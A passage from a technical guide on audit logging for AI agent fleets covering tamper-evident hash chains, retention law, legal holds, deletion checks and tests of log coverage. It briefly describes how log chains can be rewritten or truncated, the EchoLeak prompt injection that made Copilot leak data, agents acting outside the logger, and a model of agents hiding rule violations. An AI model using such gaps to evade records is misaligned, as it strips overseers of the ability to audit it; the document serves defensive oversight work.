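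The chain is weak at its end, because no later record refers to the last one. Tallam tested this by deleting one record at random in each of 2,000 trials. The chain alone revealed 88.2% of the deletions, and every deletion it missed was of the last record. When the system also periodically sent a signed copy of the latest digest elsewhere, it detected every deletion.

The 88.2% detection rate is a poor guide to real attacks, because attackers don't delete records at random. The chain alone misses a random deletion only when it removes the last record, so the rate depends on the length of the log. A miss rate of 11.8% suggests that the test logs had only about eight or nine records. With a thousand records, the chain alone would detect 99.9% of random deletions. But someone who wants to hide an intrusion would remove everything from its first step to the end of the log, and the chain alone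 would never reveal that. Copies of the latest digest limit the damage to whatever the recorder wrote after the last copy. If the recorder sends a copy every minute, the fleet's audit stream has about nine records at risk at a time, or about 15 if each high-impact action has two records.

Sharif's format starts a new chain for every session, so an attacker could delete all the records of one session without breaking any other chain. Sharif recommends storing a final digest of each session in a separate append-only system, but a session that never closed has no final digest. The recorder should therefore also register the start of every session in that system.

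An attacker who controls the store can also rewrite the log. Since SHA-256 is public, the attacker can change one record and recompute all the digests after it, and the new chain will pass every check. Signatures prevent this unless the attacker has the recorder's key. Tallam names theft of the signing key and suppression of the copied digests as the remaining risks.

Even a perfect chain shows only that nobody has changed the records since the recorder sealed them, not that they were true. If a faulty recorder writes $240 when the agent asked for $480, the chain will preserve the wrong figure. The chain also can't show that the log is complete, because an action that bypassed the recorder was never in it. Evidence that a record came before the action is only as reliable as the recorder's clock. Sharif's format has an optional field for a timestamp from an outside authority, which can show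 that a record existed by a certain time. To prove that the record came first, the investigator still needs a reliable time for the action itself, for example from the payment system.

Chains also make it harder to delete personal data, since removing a customer's details from a record changes its digest. Sharif's solution is to replace the record with a tombstone, which keeps the original's ID, time and digest so that software checking the chain can accept the change. The reader can see that someone deleted a record and the reason they gave, but can't check whether the reason was honest. The operator can avoid most of this trouble by keeping the personal data outside the chain and only a keyed digest inside it, so that the data can be deleted without changing the chain.

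## Setting how long each record is kept

If the operator deletes a record too early, the evidence is gone when somebody needs it. If the operator deletes it too late, the company holds personal data that it can't justify keeping. For each kind of record, the operator can set the retention period in three steps:

1. Find the legal minimum, if there is one.
2. Estimate how long people take to discover a problem in that workflow and then to settle it. If this is longer than the legal minimum, use it instead.
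3. Check the result against data-protection law. If the company may not hold the personal data that long, shorten the period, or remove the personal data and keep the rest.

As a formula:

retention period = min(data-protection limit, max(legal minimum, discovery time + dispute time))

The legal minimum and the time needed to discover and settle a problem both run from the day of the call, so the operator keeps each record for the longer period instead of adding the two. If the law requires six months, and a problem takes eight months to discover and four more to settle, the operator needs 12 months of records.

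### Legal minimums

Few laws mention AI agents, so an operator usually has to work out whether a broader or older rule covers the agents' records. Here are four examples.

| Rule | Who must follow it | Minimum period | Names agent records? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 19 and 26(6) | providers and deployers of high-risk AI | 6 months | no |
| US memorandum M-26-14 | federal agencies | 6 months searchable, 1 year retrievable | no, but the guidance under it does |
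| US SEC Rule 17a-4 | brokers and dealers in securities | 3 years for business communications | no |
| US HIPAA Security Rule | health providers, insurers and their contractors | 6 years for required documentation | no |

The AI Act's logging rules cover only systems the law classes as high-risk. These include AI used in employment, education and credit assessment, according to the National Law Review. *Article 12*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires such systems to be able to record events automatically "over the lifetime of the system". This requirement does not set how long anyone must store the records. The recorded events must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. The article lists specific contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition. Those contents include the start and end of each use and the people who checked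 the result.

Article 19 sets the storage period for providers, the companies that develop a system, and Article 26(6) sets it for deployers, the companies that use it. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, a deployer that controls the system's automatic logs must keep them for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose calls for it. Other EU or national law, particularly data-protection law, can override this. Financial institutions keep the logs with the documentation that financial services law already requires.

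None of these articles applies yet. In July 2026, the European Union postponed their starting date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own EU safety rules. It did not change the wording of the three articles. Systems already on the market before the date that applies to them are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Replacing an agent's model might count as a significant change, but the amendment doesn't settle this.

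The articles don't mention agents or tool calls, so applying them to agents requires interpretation. But the 2026 amendment lists "Agentic AI" as a type of AI technology, in an annex on which bodies may assess which systems, so it is reasonable to treat an agent as an AI system and the records of its tool calls as its logs. The law doesn't specify whether an operator may sample those calls, but Article 26(6) appears to require the deployer to keep any record the system generates automatically for six months. Deleting sampled reads after 30 days would therefore be hard to defend in a high-risk workflow.

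The amendment also lets the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, order companies it supervises to retain data and documents. The office can impose a fine up to five years after an infringement. A provider that expects to defend itself may want to keep its logs that long as evidence, though the time limit doesn't require it to.

### US government, finance and health rules

The best-known US government rule on log retention, memorandum M-21-31, is no longer in force. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued it in 2021 under the title *Improving the Federal Government's Investigative and Remediation Capabilities Related to Cybersecurity Incidents*. The most common retention period under it was 30 months, according to the US National Archives (NARA).

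OMB's *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (2026) rescinded the memorandum on 22 May 2026. OMB explained that the "retention of vast quantities of logging data without clear utility" had been neither feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies. According to Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026), 20 of 23 agencies missed the August 2023 deadline for the highest logging level. The agencies blamed a lack of staff, technical difficulties and poor sharing of information about threats, so the long retention period was probably only part of the problem.

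The new memorandum, M-26-14, requires agencies to keep logs searchable for six months and retrievable for a year. "Searchable" means analysts can use the data immediately, and "retrievable" means they may first have to prepare it, for example by moving it out of an archive. The rule extends to systems that contractors run for an agency, but not to national security systems.

M-26-14 mentions AI as a tool that attackers use and as a way to analyse logs, but not as a source of records. CISA published detailed guidance under the memorandum in August 2026. Barmettler (2026), in *CISA's Logging Reference Architecture Is Here and the Clock Just Started*, reports that under this guidance agencies should log prompts, model outputs, and agents' decisions and actions. Barmettler, whose company sells help with compliance, also points out that an agency can reach the memorandum's "Advanced" level with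 three months of searchable logs and still break its six-month rule.

A federal agency has to check its current records schedule before deleting any logs, even if M-26-14 would allow it to delete them after a year. According to NARA, only a NARA-approved schedule can authorize the disposal of federal records, and OMB says the new minimums don't override these schedules.

Private companies face rules for their own industries. Rule 17a-4 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission requires brokers to keep communications about their business for three years, the first two in an easily accessible place. An email that an agent sends to a client for the broker presumably counts as a business communication. The rule doesn't mention the tool calls behind the email, such as the agent's lookup of the client's account.

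The Security Rule under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, requires organisations to record and examine activity in systems that hold electronic patient data. A separate provision requires them to keep certain documentation for six years. The rule doesn't clearly say whether this documentation includes activity logs, so keeping logs of an agent's reads of patient files for six years is based on a cautious interpretation. The US health department proposed an extensive revision of the rule in January 2025, so operators should check the current text.

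None of the four rules covers the shop's support agent, so there is no legal minimum retention period for its tool-call records, though tax and accounting law will require the shop to keep a record of the payment itself.

### How long problems take to surface

Anthropic did not discover the January 2026 incident involving Claude Opus 4.6 until August. The gap was at least 182 days, counting from 31 January to 1 August. Under a 180-day limit, Anthropic would have deleted the transcript before anyone knew it mattered. The AI Act's six-month minimum retention period would also have ended by 31 July.

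Anthropic still needed the transcript after discovery, because its agreement with METR for an independent investigation runs for eight weeks and allows an extension. Including the time before discovery, the company needed the transcript for at least about eight months, plus the time it took to arrange the investigation.

Common advice on log retention allows much less time. AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP03 Implement structured logging and comprehensive audit trails* recommends 7 to 14 days for debugging logs, 30 to 90 days for operational logs and one to seven years for compliance logs. AWS puts incident investigation in the operational group. A company that followed this advice and filed the January transcript as an operational log would have deleted it by around the end of April.

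One incident proves that 180 days can be too short, but it doesn't show how long is enough. An operator can estimate that from its own history by noting when each past problem happened, when somebody noticed it and when the company settled it. A period that covers 95% of past cases is more sensible than the average, which would miss the slower ones. Records of actions that could do serious harm should be kept longer.

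These estimates can be badly biased if the operator finds its problems by reading logs. If the operator deletes every record after 90 days, every problem it finds in the log will be less than 90 days old, so 90 days will seem long enough. Complaints, returned payments and annual audits don't depend on the log, so they give a better idea of the longest delays.

The delay also depends on who loses from the mistake. A customer who receives $24 instead of $240 will probably complain within days, but one who receives $480 may never mention it, and the shop might not notice until the yearly audit.

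### The same read in two workflows

Suppose a marketing agent and a credit agent run the same query on customers' payment histories in the shop's database. The marketing agent uses the result to decide who gets a discount on coffee beans, and the credit agent uses it to decide whether a customer may pay for a $900 machine in instalments. The logger classes both calls as sensitive reads, and the two records look almost identical.

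| | Marketing | Credit decision |
|---|---|---|
| Likely harm from a mistake | an unwanted or missing offer | an unfair refusal, or a debt the customer can't repay |
| How the shop finds out | a complaint, or an unusual number of reads | a challenge from the customer, or an audit of many decisions |
| EU legal minimum | none specific to AI | 6 months from December 2027, if the system is high-risk |
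| Suggested period | 1 year | 3 years |

If the refused customer asks for an explanation 14 months later, the shop needs the log of what the query returned at the time, because the database may have changed since. A one-year limit for all sensitive reads would have deleted that log. Discrimination can take even longer to discover, because it may show only when somebody compares hundreds of decisions.

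Keeping every sensitive read for three years would solve this, but it would also needlessly triple the marketing data on file. It is better to give each workflow its own minimum retention period. The agent's runtime labels each run with its workflow, and the deletion software applies the workflow's period or the call's own period, whichever is longer.

The label has to cover the whole run. If a customer replies to the discount offer by applying for instalments, the agent may use payment data it fetched earlier for marketing. The longer retention period should then apply to the records of those earlier reads.

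This costs very little. If the shop handled 500 credit applications a day and kept full records of all 20 calls in each run, three years of records would come to 219 GB, which costs about $5 a month to keep in Amazon's standard storage.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) similarly suggests keeping records longer for agents in riskier settings, even before anyone reports an incident. Examples include agents that help with financial decisions, can make purchases or view weapon-related content.

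### Limits from data-protection law

By contrast, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits how long a company can keep data that identifies people. Article 5(1)(e) allows the company to keep it for "no longer than is necessary" for its purpose. The article gives no number of days, so the company has to choose a period and be able to justify it. It must also tell people what the period is or how it decides. For example, if customers have three years to bring a claim over a refund, that is a better justification than a vague possibility that the data will be needed one day.

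A customer can also ask the company to erase their data early. The company can refuse if it needs the data to meet a legal obligation or to bring or defend a legal claim. These exceptions could cover the record of a disputed refund, but probably not a log entry showing that an agent looked up the same customer's delivery address.

The limit applies only to data that can be linked to a person. After a year, the operator could remove the customer's name, card reference and message from the refund record, and keep the amount, the rule and the result. But if the record contains an order number that leads back to the customer, it is still personal data. Complete anonymisation would make the record useless in that customer's dispute, so it suits old records that the shop needs only for statistics.

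AWS recommends removing personal data before the record reaches storage, which it calls the only reliable place to do it. This is good advice for debugging logs but risky for high-impact actions, because the personal data may be the evidence. If an agent emails an order to the wrong customer and the logger has erased the address, nobody can tell from the log where the order went. The operator can instead put such data in the separate content store described earlier, with few readers and its own deletion date.

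### Complete logs or early deletion

Ezell and colleagues argue that developers and deployers should by default store the complete inputs and outputs of both the model and the software around it for an initial period, and keep them longer if an incident needs further investigation. They illustrate the need with EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. The public reports describe what happened, but to establish why the agent obeyed, investigators would need the email it read, the intermediate prompts and the model's reasoning.

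The paper doesn't specify the length of the initial period. As an example of similar practice, it cites Anthropic's 2025 terms, under which the company stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies.

An extension works only if somebody notices the problem before the initial period ends. Nobody would have extended storage of the January transcript, because for about half a year nobody knew there was anything to investigate. The initial period therefore has to be long enough for somebody to discover the problem, and the extension can cover the investigation.

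The records also depend on other documents. The denial of the $480 refund cites revision 12 of the `refund-limit` rule, and that citation is useless if the shop has since overwritten the revision. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping change logs for models and the software around them. The operator should keep these logs, along with old prompts and rules, for as long as any record refers to them. They take up very little space.

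The case for early deletion is that stored data can always leak, and that a company doesn't fully control what happens to the data it stores. In May 2025, in a copyright case brought by the New York Times and other publishers, a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered conversations that users had deleted themselves, which OpenAI normally removes within 30 days. The obligation to preserve new data ended in September 2025, but until then OpenAI couldn't keep its usual promise to its users. The court later ordered the company to give the plaintiffs 20 million de-identified conversations.

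The order didn't affect business customers with zero-retention agreements, since OpenAI stored none of their conversations under those agreements. Ezell and colleagues report that both OpenAI and Anthropic offered such agreements to approved customers in 2025. They concede that these agreements may make a thorough investigation impossible, but suggest that strict conditions for approval could at least reduce misuse.

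A zero-retention agreement covers only the model provider's copy, so the shop can still keep its own log of every refund. The shop needs that log more under such an agreement, because the provider can't help reconstruct a run. The agreement also improves privacy by keeping customers' conversations in one place instead of two.

The case for early deletion is strongest for conversations and routine reads, which reveal a lot about people and rarely matter later. It is much weaker for payments and other high-impact actions. Deleting the agent's record of a refund after 30 days would do little to protect the customer, because the payment system still has their details, but it would remove the explanation of why the agent issued the refund.

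### A schedule for the fleet

The following schedule uses the 9.8 GB a day from the scheme that samples routine reads but keeps all reads from runs with a high-impact action or a denial. At steady state, the amount stored is the daily volume times the number of days kept.

| Records | GB per day | Kept for | TB held |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| High-impact actions and denials | 0.26 | 3 years | 0.28 |
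| Routine reads from the same runs | 3.90 | 3 years | 4.27 |
| Reversible writes | 3.74 | 1 year | 1.37 |
| Sensitive reads | 1.00 | 1 year | 0.37 |
| Metadata of routine reads | 0.38 | 1 year | 0.14 |
| Sampled routine reads from other runs | 0.56 | 30 days | 0.02 |
| Total | 9.8 | | 6.4 |

Keeping full records of everything for three years would take 21.9 TB. Once the store reaches full size, the schedule costs about $148 a month at Amazon's standard rate, compared with $504 for keeping everything. More importantly, the company holds the content of 18 million sensitive reads under the schedule, instead of 55 million.

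Three years is an assumption about how long customers and auditors can raise a problem, and it won't fit every country. In Germany, most contract claims expire three years after the end of the year in which they arose, so a claim from January can last almost four years. In England, the limit for an ordinary contract claim is six years. A shop with customers in both countries might keep refund records longer than this schedule specifies, but it would need to justify the longer period to its data-protection regulator.

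Two-thirds of the stored data consists of routine reads that agents made in runs with a high-impact action or a denial. Keeping these reads for only one year would reduce the total to 3.6 TB and save about $65 a month. But in the second and third years, the operator would be unable to find the web page behind a suspicious refund. Few disputes will need that page, but the saving is too small to justify working out which ones will.

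The schedule can also delete records that longer-lived ones depend on. In the coffee machine run, the refund record is kept for three years, but the record of the agent opening the order is deleted after one. If the refund record only points to the order's content, that content will be missing for the last two years. Keeping the full content of one sensitive read from each of these 13,000 daily runs for the extra two years would add 190 GB and retain 9.5 million more views of personal data. Keeping only the metadata and the order's ID would add about 5 GB. The ID is usually enough to recover what the agent saw if the order system keeps old versions.

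The 30-day and one-year periods are only defaults. Every record from the shop's credit runs needs to be kept for three years. From December 2027, any high-risk workflow's 30-day records need to be kept for at least six months.

### Searchable, archived and locked storage

Engineers search recent records often and old ones rarely, so the operator doesn't have to pay for three years of fast search. Help Net Security's *CISA’s logging guidance works beyond government* reports that CISA distinguishes searchable, retrievable and immutable data, and treats the choice between them as one of the most important storage decisions.

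If the fleet follows the federal minimum and keeps six months of records searchable, the search service holds about 1.7 TB and cheaper storage holds 4.7 TB. At Elastic's starting prices, the searchable records cost about $59 a month, including the charge for adding them. The older records cost $109 a month in Amazon's standard storage, or about $5 in its cheapest archive class, at roughly $0.001 per GB a month. Retrieving records from that archive can take 12 hours or more, which is acceptable for a two-year-old dispute.

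CISA also warns against keeping the only long-term copy of the logs in the search service. Such services often process records as they arrive, and a summary may omit details an investigator later needs. The operator should write the original records to object storage first, then send a copy to the search service.

Some storage can also block deletion. For compliance logs, AWS recommends S3 Object Lock in Compliance mode. No user, including the account's owner, can then delete a file before its retention period ends. This stops an attacker or a dishonest employee from removing evidence, but it also stops the company from erasing a customer's data on request or correcting a lock mistakenly set to 30 years instead of three. The lock therefore suits audit records that contain keyed digests in place of personal data. The personal data should stay in the unlocked content store.

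Expiry dates also affect how the operator groups records into files. If each run is stored as a single file, a refund run's file will contain some records that expire after one year and others that expire after three. The system would then have to rewrite the file after a year or keep everything for three. Writing a separate file for each retention period avoids this. Each run then produces at most three files, which raises the charge for writing them from $7.50 to at most $22.50 a month.

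### Legal holds

A legal hold suspends deletion of records that may be relevant to a lawsuit or investigation. In US courts, the duty to preserve evidence begins when a company can reasonably expect a lawsuit, which may be well before any court order. An operator whose normal schedule deletes relevant records after that point may face court penalties.

Suppose that in the 35th month a customer's lawyer writes to the shop about the $240 refund. The shop searches for every run that involved order 90417 and marks those records as held. The deletion software skips any record with this mark. When the dispute ends, somebody lifts the hold and the normal schedule applies again, so the next time the software runs, it deletes any of those records already past their deletion date.

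The hold should cover only particular runs, customers or dates wherever possible. Stopping all deletion is simpler, but after a year the fleet would have kept about 3.6 TB of records that should have been deleted, including 18 million sensitive reads. A court can still impose a broad hold, as it did in OpenAI's case, but a company that can already separate the relevant records is in a better position to propose a narrower one.

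Holds also have to cover every place where the records exist. The store that keeps complete runs for only a week is the easiest to forget, and it loses data fastest. If a complaint arrives on Thursday about a run from the previous Friday, the shop may have only a few hours to save the routine reads that its rules would otherwise discard.

### Verifying deletion

Deleting a file from a storage service doesn't always remove the data. If the service keeps old versions, a deletion may only hide the latest one. Other copies may remain in the search index, in backups and in files that engineers exported.

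The operator can encrypt the content before copying it anywhere, then destroy the key when the retention period ends. This makes every encrypted copy unreadable at once, including those in backups. A separate key for each day and retention period is enough for scheduled deletion, but erasing one customer's data early requires a separate key for each customer. Destroying a key doesn't affect copies that somebody has already decrypted and saved elsewhere, so the operator should limit exports and give them expiry dates too.

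After each deletion run, the software should record how many records were due for deletion, how many it removed and how many it skipped because of a hold. The first number should equal the sum of the other two. A separate program can pick expired record IDs at random and look for them in the main store, the index, the archive and a restored backup. It should find only those under a hold.

A dishonest insider could also use deletion to destroy evidence, so no single person should be able to shorten a retention period or lift a hold. At the highest level in OMB's model, agencies need two approvals before they retire logs. For the fleet, two people could approve each change to the schedule, and the software could then run the daily deletions without further approval.

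## Checking that the policy records what it promises

A policy can require a full record of every refund, and records can still be missing or incomplete without anyone noticing, because people rarely look for a record until they need it. An operator can check for these gaps with four tests, starting with the one that needs the least preparation.

### Comparing the log with the receiving systems

The payment system and the mail server keep their own records of what the agents did. The operator exports a day's payments and emails from the agents' accounts and looks for a full record of each one in the agent log.

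Suppose all 8,000 of the fleet's high-impact actions that day were payments and emails, and 7,880 of them have a matching full record. Coverage is 7,880/8,000, or 98.5%. The policy promised 100%, so the log fails the test and somebody has to explain the 120 gaps. The metadata usually points to the cause, as in this made-up breakdown:

| What the log holds | Probable cause | Payments | Emails |
|---|---|---:|---:|
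| metadata labelled as a routine read | misclassification | 76 | 0 |
| metadata labelled for full capture, but no content | data dropped in the pipeline | 4 | 10 |
| nothing | a call outside the instrumented path | 20 | 10 |
| Total gaps | | 100 | 20 |

If 2,000 of the actions were payments, payment coverage is 95%, compared with 99.7% for emails. All 76 misclassified payments might come from one new payment service, and correcting a single rule would then close most of the gaps. The true number of misclassified payments is probably about 80, because the 5% sample of routine reads would have kept about four of them by chance.

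The 30 actions with no record are the most worrying. An agent may have written a script that called the payment system directly. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, describes a similar hypothetical case in which a mail gateway shows four emails from an agent's account, but the agent's signed log has only three. The log passes every integrity check. The extra email may have gone out by a route that the logger doesn't cover, its entry may have been lost, or a colleague may have been using the agent's account. Giving agents their own accounts rules out most cases of colleagues using them. Attaching the call ID to every payment and email also helps, since staff who match records by amount and time can't tell two identical refunds apart.

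Zhao recommends matching in both directions, so the operator should also look for logged refunds that the payment system doesn't have. Some of these mismatches will be harmless, because if the recorder writes before each action, a crash can leave a record of a refund that never happened. In *No Decision Without a Record*, Shaw (2026) tested a system that records each permission decision before sending it to the agent's software. When Shaw deliberately caused faults, 3.6% of decisions arrived after the two-second limit at which that software would normally have given up. A record that an action was allowed therefore doesn't prove that the action happened.

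The other tiers need different comparisons:

- For sensitive reads, the order system's access log should match the 50,000 daily metadata records.
- For reversible writes, the ticket system's edit history gives the total. With 187,000 writes sampled independently at 20%, the log should have 37,400 full records, give or take about 350.
- For denials, the operator needs the policy engine's own log.
- For routine reads of outside websites, the operator usually has no second record.

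A second record can reveal what an agent's own log leaves out. For *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran coding agents in a sandbox that kept its own record of messages to and from the model, processes and changed files. One agent, SWE-agent, rejected any model reply that contained several tool calls at once, and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. Replies were missing from its log for this or one other reason in 19 of its 28 runs with GPT-5.5. A policy of keeping every denial would have failed there, and the log would not have shown the failure.

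The researchers also altered 66 records from the GPT-5.5 runs by adding, removing or changing one item. Comparing each record with the ledger revealed 64 of the alterations, with no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. In a separate set of 115 altered records, the best model noticed only about half of the alterations by reading the records, and panels of three people noticed 37%. An operator therefore can't replace the comparison with the ledger by reading the log carefully. But the comparison will still miss any action that neither system recorded.

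### Triggering test actions and test denials

A day's records cover only what the agents did that day. To check that other actions are logged, the operator can have agents refund $1 to a company card, email a test mailbox, or give a dummy account administrator rights and then remove them. To check that denials are logged, the operator can have an agent request a $480 refund on a test order or try to open a file outside its sandbox. Every tool on the operator's list needs at least one test, and so does every control that can refuse a call.

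Some tests should target known weak points, such as a refund an hour into a run, a payment by a subagent, or a shell command that lists a folder and then deletes a temporary file.

The test passes if a record of every action reaches the store within a set time, say ten minutes, with the right tier and all its fields. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes whether an action appears in the log from whether enough of its fields survive to reconstruct it. A database call logged without its query appears in the log but is hard to reconstruct. One missing field can also make a rule impossible to check. For example, nobody can tell whether a $480 refund was allowed if the record lacks the approval field.

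Kubo's *We Couldn't Reconstruct What an AI Agent Did to Our Kubernetes API* (2026) describes a team that was running agents on Kubernetes and realised that when something went wrong, it couldn't tell from its audit log who had done what, or why. The cause was a gap in the audit settings, which a few test actions would probably have exposed.

The operator should also confirm that the test can fail. Shaw caused 13 kinds of fault, including database crashes, network cuts and full storage, over 70 runs and 155,946 requests. A separate program listed the answers it received and compared the list with the log, and every answer had a record. Shaw then changed a database setting so that the database confirmed each record before saving it to disk. Crashes then lost seven decisions over five runs. The program found all seven, although every hash chain still passed its check. More simply, an operator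 can switch off logging for one test tool and see whether the test reports the missing records.

Shaw's results come from one laptop. The workload contained no requests that the system blocked, so the results don't show whether records of denials would survive the same crashes.

Test actions are good at finding wrong settings but often miss occasional losses. If the pipeline drops 1% of full records, a set of 20 test actions has an 82% chance of passing anyway. Test actions also can't cover a tool that nobody knows the agents have. The operator should keep the list of test actions outside the log, since a "test" label on the calls could make the logger handle them differently.

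### Replaying past incidents

Even if the system keeps every record the policy requires, those records may not be enough to explain an incident. To test this, the operator copies full traces of past incidents and deletes from the copies whatever the proposed policy would not have kept. An investigator who doesn't know the case then tries to work out from the remaining records what the agent did, what led it to do so and whether a rule allowed it. A second investigator answers the same questions from the full trace. If the second investigator can't explain the incident either, the deleted records were not the reason the first one failed.

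One replay can mislead because the sampling is random. If a hidden instruction on a courier's page caused a wrong refund, a 5% sample would keep that page in about one replay in 20. The operator can repeat the replay many times or calculate the chance that the page is kept. A sensible standard is that investigators can explain every serious incident, whichever records the sample happens to keep.

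The questions must cover more than whether something went wrong, because thin records are enough to establish that. For *TelemetrySuffBench*, Zhu and Pu (2026) generated 312 traces and planted a fault in 216 of them. In each of the 216, a component chose a valid reference to the wrong record, and a later step updated that record. They tested whether five AI models could detect the failure and find the step where it began.

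| What the models received | Detection score (F1) | Correct first step |
|---|---:|---:|
| Full trace | 99.3–100% | 33.8–97.2% |
| Metadata, including tool arguments | 99.5–100% | at most 0.5% |

With metadata alone, the models nearly always named the step where the damage appeared as the origin. When the researchers removed only the content of the faulty decision from the full trace, no model found the origin in any case. When detailed traces fitted two origins equally well, two of the five models always guessed one, despite instructions to say when the evidence was insufficient. An operator who uses a model as the investigator should therefore score its answers against the known cause.

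The gap is smaller for failures that nobody planted. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 220 failed runs from three agent systems. Given only the agents' outputs, their automated method found the decisive step in about 17% of cases. Full traces raised that to 30%, a large improvement that still left most of the answers wrong.

There is also evidence that less data can help. *Gleaner* (Yang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) replayed 1.4 million traces from 161 planted faults through several samplers, including its own, which favours unusual traces and avoids near-duplicates. Software for finding the cause of a fault was more accurate with the 1% of traces this sampler chose than with all of them. The traces came from ordinary services, and the result applies to debugging, not to disputes over a single refund.

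The replay should also check that the policy would have kept a normal run of the same task for comparison.

A replay can test a logging policy only against incidents that somebody discovered. Even a policy adjusted until it passes may not record what is needed to investigate the next incident.

### How well a full trace explains a failure

Two studies planted faults in working agent systems, which gives a better idea of what an operator can expect from complete logs. In *When Agentic Executions Fail*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) used five applications, including one that writes database queries and one that screens job candidates. They ran each application on five inputs, once normally and once with each of ten faults, which produced 275 traces. They checked that every fault had actually occurred and removed anything that would give away the answer. Five AI models then had to identify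 the fault from a single trace.

The best model, DeepSeek-v4-pro, named the right fault in 24.8% of the faulty runs, compared with about 9% for random guessing. It found the right component in 31% of cases, and both the fault and the component in 22%. Its results varied greatly by fault:

| Planted fault | Runs with the right fault in the top three guesses |
|---|---:|
| A tool returns an error | 24 of 25 |
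| A tool responds 15 seconds late | 11 of 25 |
| A tool's output is corrupted | 4 of 25 |
| An agent repeats the same call | 2 of 25 |
| A safety check passes a request it should block | 1 of 25 |

The last row, the bypassed safety check, matters most for a logging policy. The trace contained an ordinary "pass" from the check, so the models usually concluded that nothing was wrong. Adding a normal run for comparison raised one model's success with oversized inputs by 55 percentage points, but didn't help with the bypassed check. To find such a bypass, an investigator needs both the request and the rule that should have blocked it, and has to apply the rule again.

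These scores probably understate what better tools could do. The models had no examples or special training, and the researchers didn't try simple rule-based checks, which could easily count repeated calls. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) describes software that turns a trace into a structured summary and then checks it for broken rules, and reports substantially better results than earlier methods.

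Shortening the traces also need not reduce accuracy. The full traces had a median length of about 108,000 tokens. When Zhang and colleagues condensed each span to one line, DeepSeek's accuracy rose slightly, from 21.6% to 24.8%, and the cost for the whole set fell from $16.45 to $1.91. An operator can therefore give reviewers a short version first and keep the full records for questions that need more detail.

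In the other study, *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering*, Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues (2026) measured how a small fault spreads. They added a one-second delay to a single step and ran 30 programming tasks five times under each condition. In a simple two-agent system, runs took 1.1 to 1.3 seconds longer on average. In ChatDev, where several agents discuss, write and test software, the average run took 48 seconds longer when the delay was in a model call and 59 seconds longer when it was in a message between agents.

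The medians were much lower, at 13.9 and 6.6 seconds, so a few very slow runs raised the averages. Agents also do the same task differently each time, which may account for some of the difference. Still, a policy that kept only the slowest steps could easily discard the one-second delay that started the slowdown. Operators could use the tool to plant lost messages and malformed tool responses in their own tests, though it doesn't diagnose faults.

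The steps after a fault are useful evidence too. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) compared a detector that remembers earlier steps with one that doesn't. In 1,002 runs with planted faults, the detector with memory led by 0.09 when at most three steps followed the fault and by 0.40 when at least nine did. This supports recording the rest of a run after a denial, instead of only the next few calls.

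### Capturing everything for a random period

Misclassified reads can escape all the earlier tests, because they may leave no trace in another system and may never have been linked to an incident. The operator can look for them by picking a random hour and fully recording every run that starts in that hour, until the run ends. For the fleet, that is about 2,100 runs, 42,000 calls and 0.8 GB. Software then marks which of these records the normal policy would have kept.

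A reviewer checks the calls that the policy would have dropped. If the reviewer reads 1,000 of the hour's 31,250 routine reads and finds no misclassified actions, the rule of three implies there could still be up to 2,250 misclassified actions a day. That is a weak result for a fleet with 8,000 high-impact actions. If a model checks all 31,250 and finds none, the limit falls to 72 a day, provided the model recognises such actions and the hour was typical. Spreading the same amount of capture over many short periods reduces the effect of an unusual hour.

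The full records from this period also show whether the normal sample gives accurate estimates. If they contain 310 reads with a wrong argument, the weighted estimate from the 5% sample should usually be within about 150 of that. A larger difference, especially if it recurs, suggests that the sampler is selecting some calls too often or storing the wrong sampling rates.

Agents shouldn't be able to access the records or find out when full capture is on. *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes an economic model by Joshua Gans and Richard Holden in which an agent can break a rule and try to hide it. In the model, more frequent random checks deter some violations but encourage the agent to conceal the rest more thoroughly. This is a theoretical prediction, not a measurement of real agents.

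An hour a week covers 0.6% of the time, so this test will probably miss a fault that happens once a month. It also can't reveal calls that never reach the logger. The hour's records include the content of about 2,100 sensitive reads, which the operator should delete as soon as the comparison is finished.

### Approving changes to the policy

A logging policy that passes its tests today may not pass next month if anyone can edit a sampling rate. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes developers responsible for building an agent's logging and deployers responsible for configuring it to suit their use. The shop should therefore approve its own tiers and rates instead of accepting the supplier's defaults.

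The engineers who pay for storage have a reason to record less, so they shouldn't decide alone. Any change that reduces recording should need approval from both the workflow's owner and someone who would investigate incidents, such as the head of security. A change that increases recording can take effect with one approval, unless it adds personal data, in which case the person responsible for privacy should agree first. If a full disk forces an emergency cut, the cut should expire after a day unless both approvers extend it. No agent's account should be able to edit or approve the policy, including the accounts of coding agents that maintain other configuration files.

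Before a reduction in logging takes effect, the operator should repeat the test actions and the replay with the new settings. The comparison with the receiving systems can follow a day later.

Every record, including metadata, should carry the logging policy version, tier, matching rule and sampling rate that applied to it. *Enabling Multi-Dimensional Distributed Trace Comparison with Contrast* (2026) notes that tracing systems typically discard the reason for a sampling decision after selecting a trace. Without the version, an investigator can't tell whether missing content is a fault. If version 6 sampled web requests at 5% and version 7 keeps them all, a request without a full record is normal under version 6 but a fault under version 7.

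Each record needs the version number because some machines may run the old version for hours after the new one comes out, so the date of the change doesn't show which version a machine was using. The version number also speeds up the search for causes. If all 76 misclassified payments carry version 7, the engineer can start with what changed between versions 6 and 7. At about 40 bytes a record, these fields would add 40 MB a day to the fleet's log.
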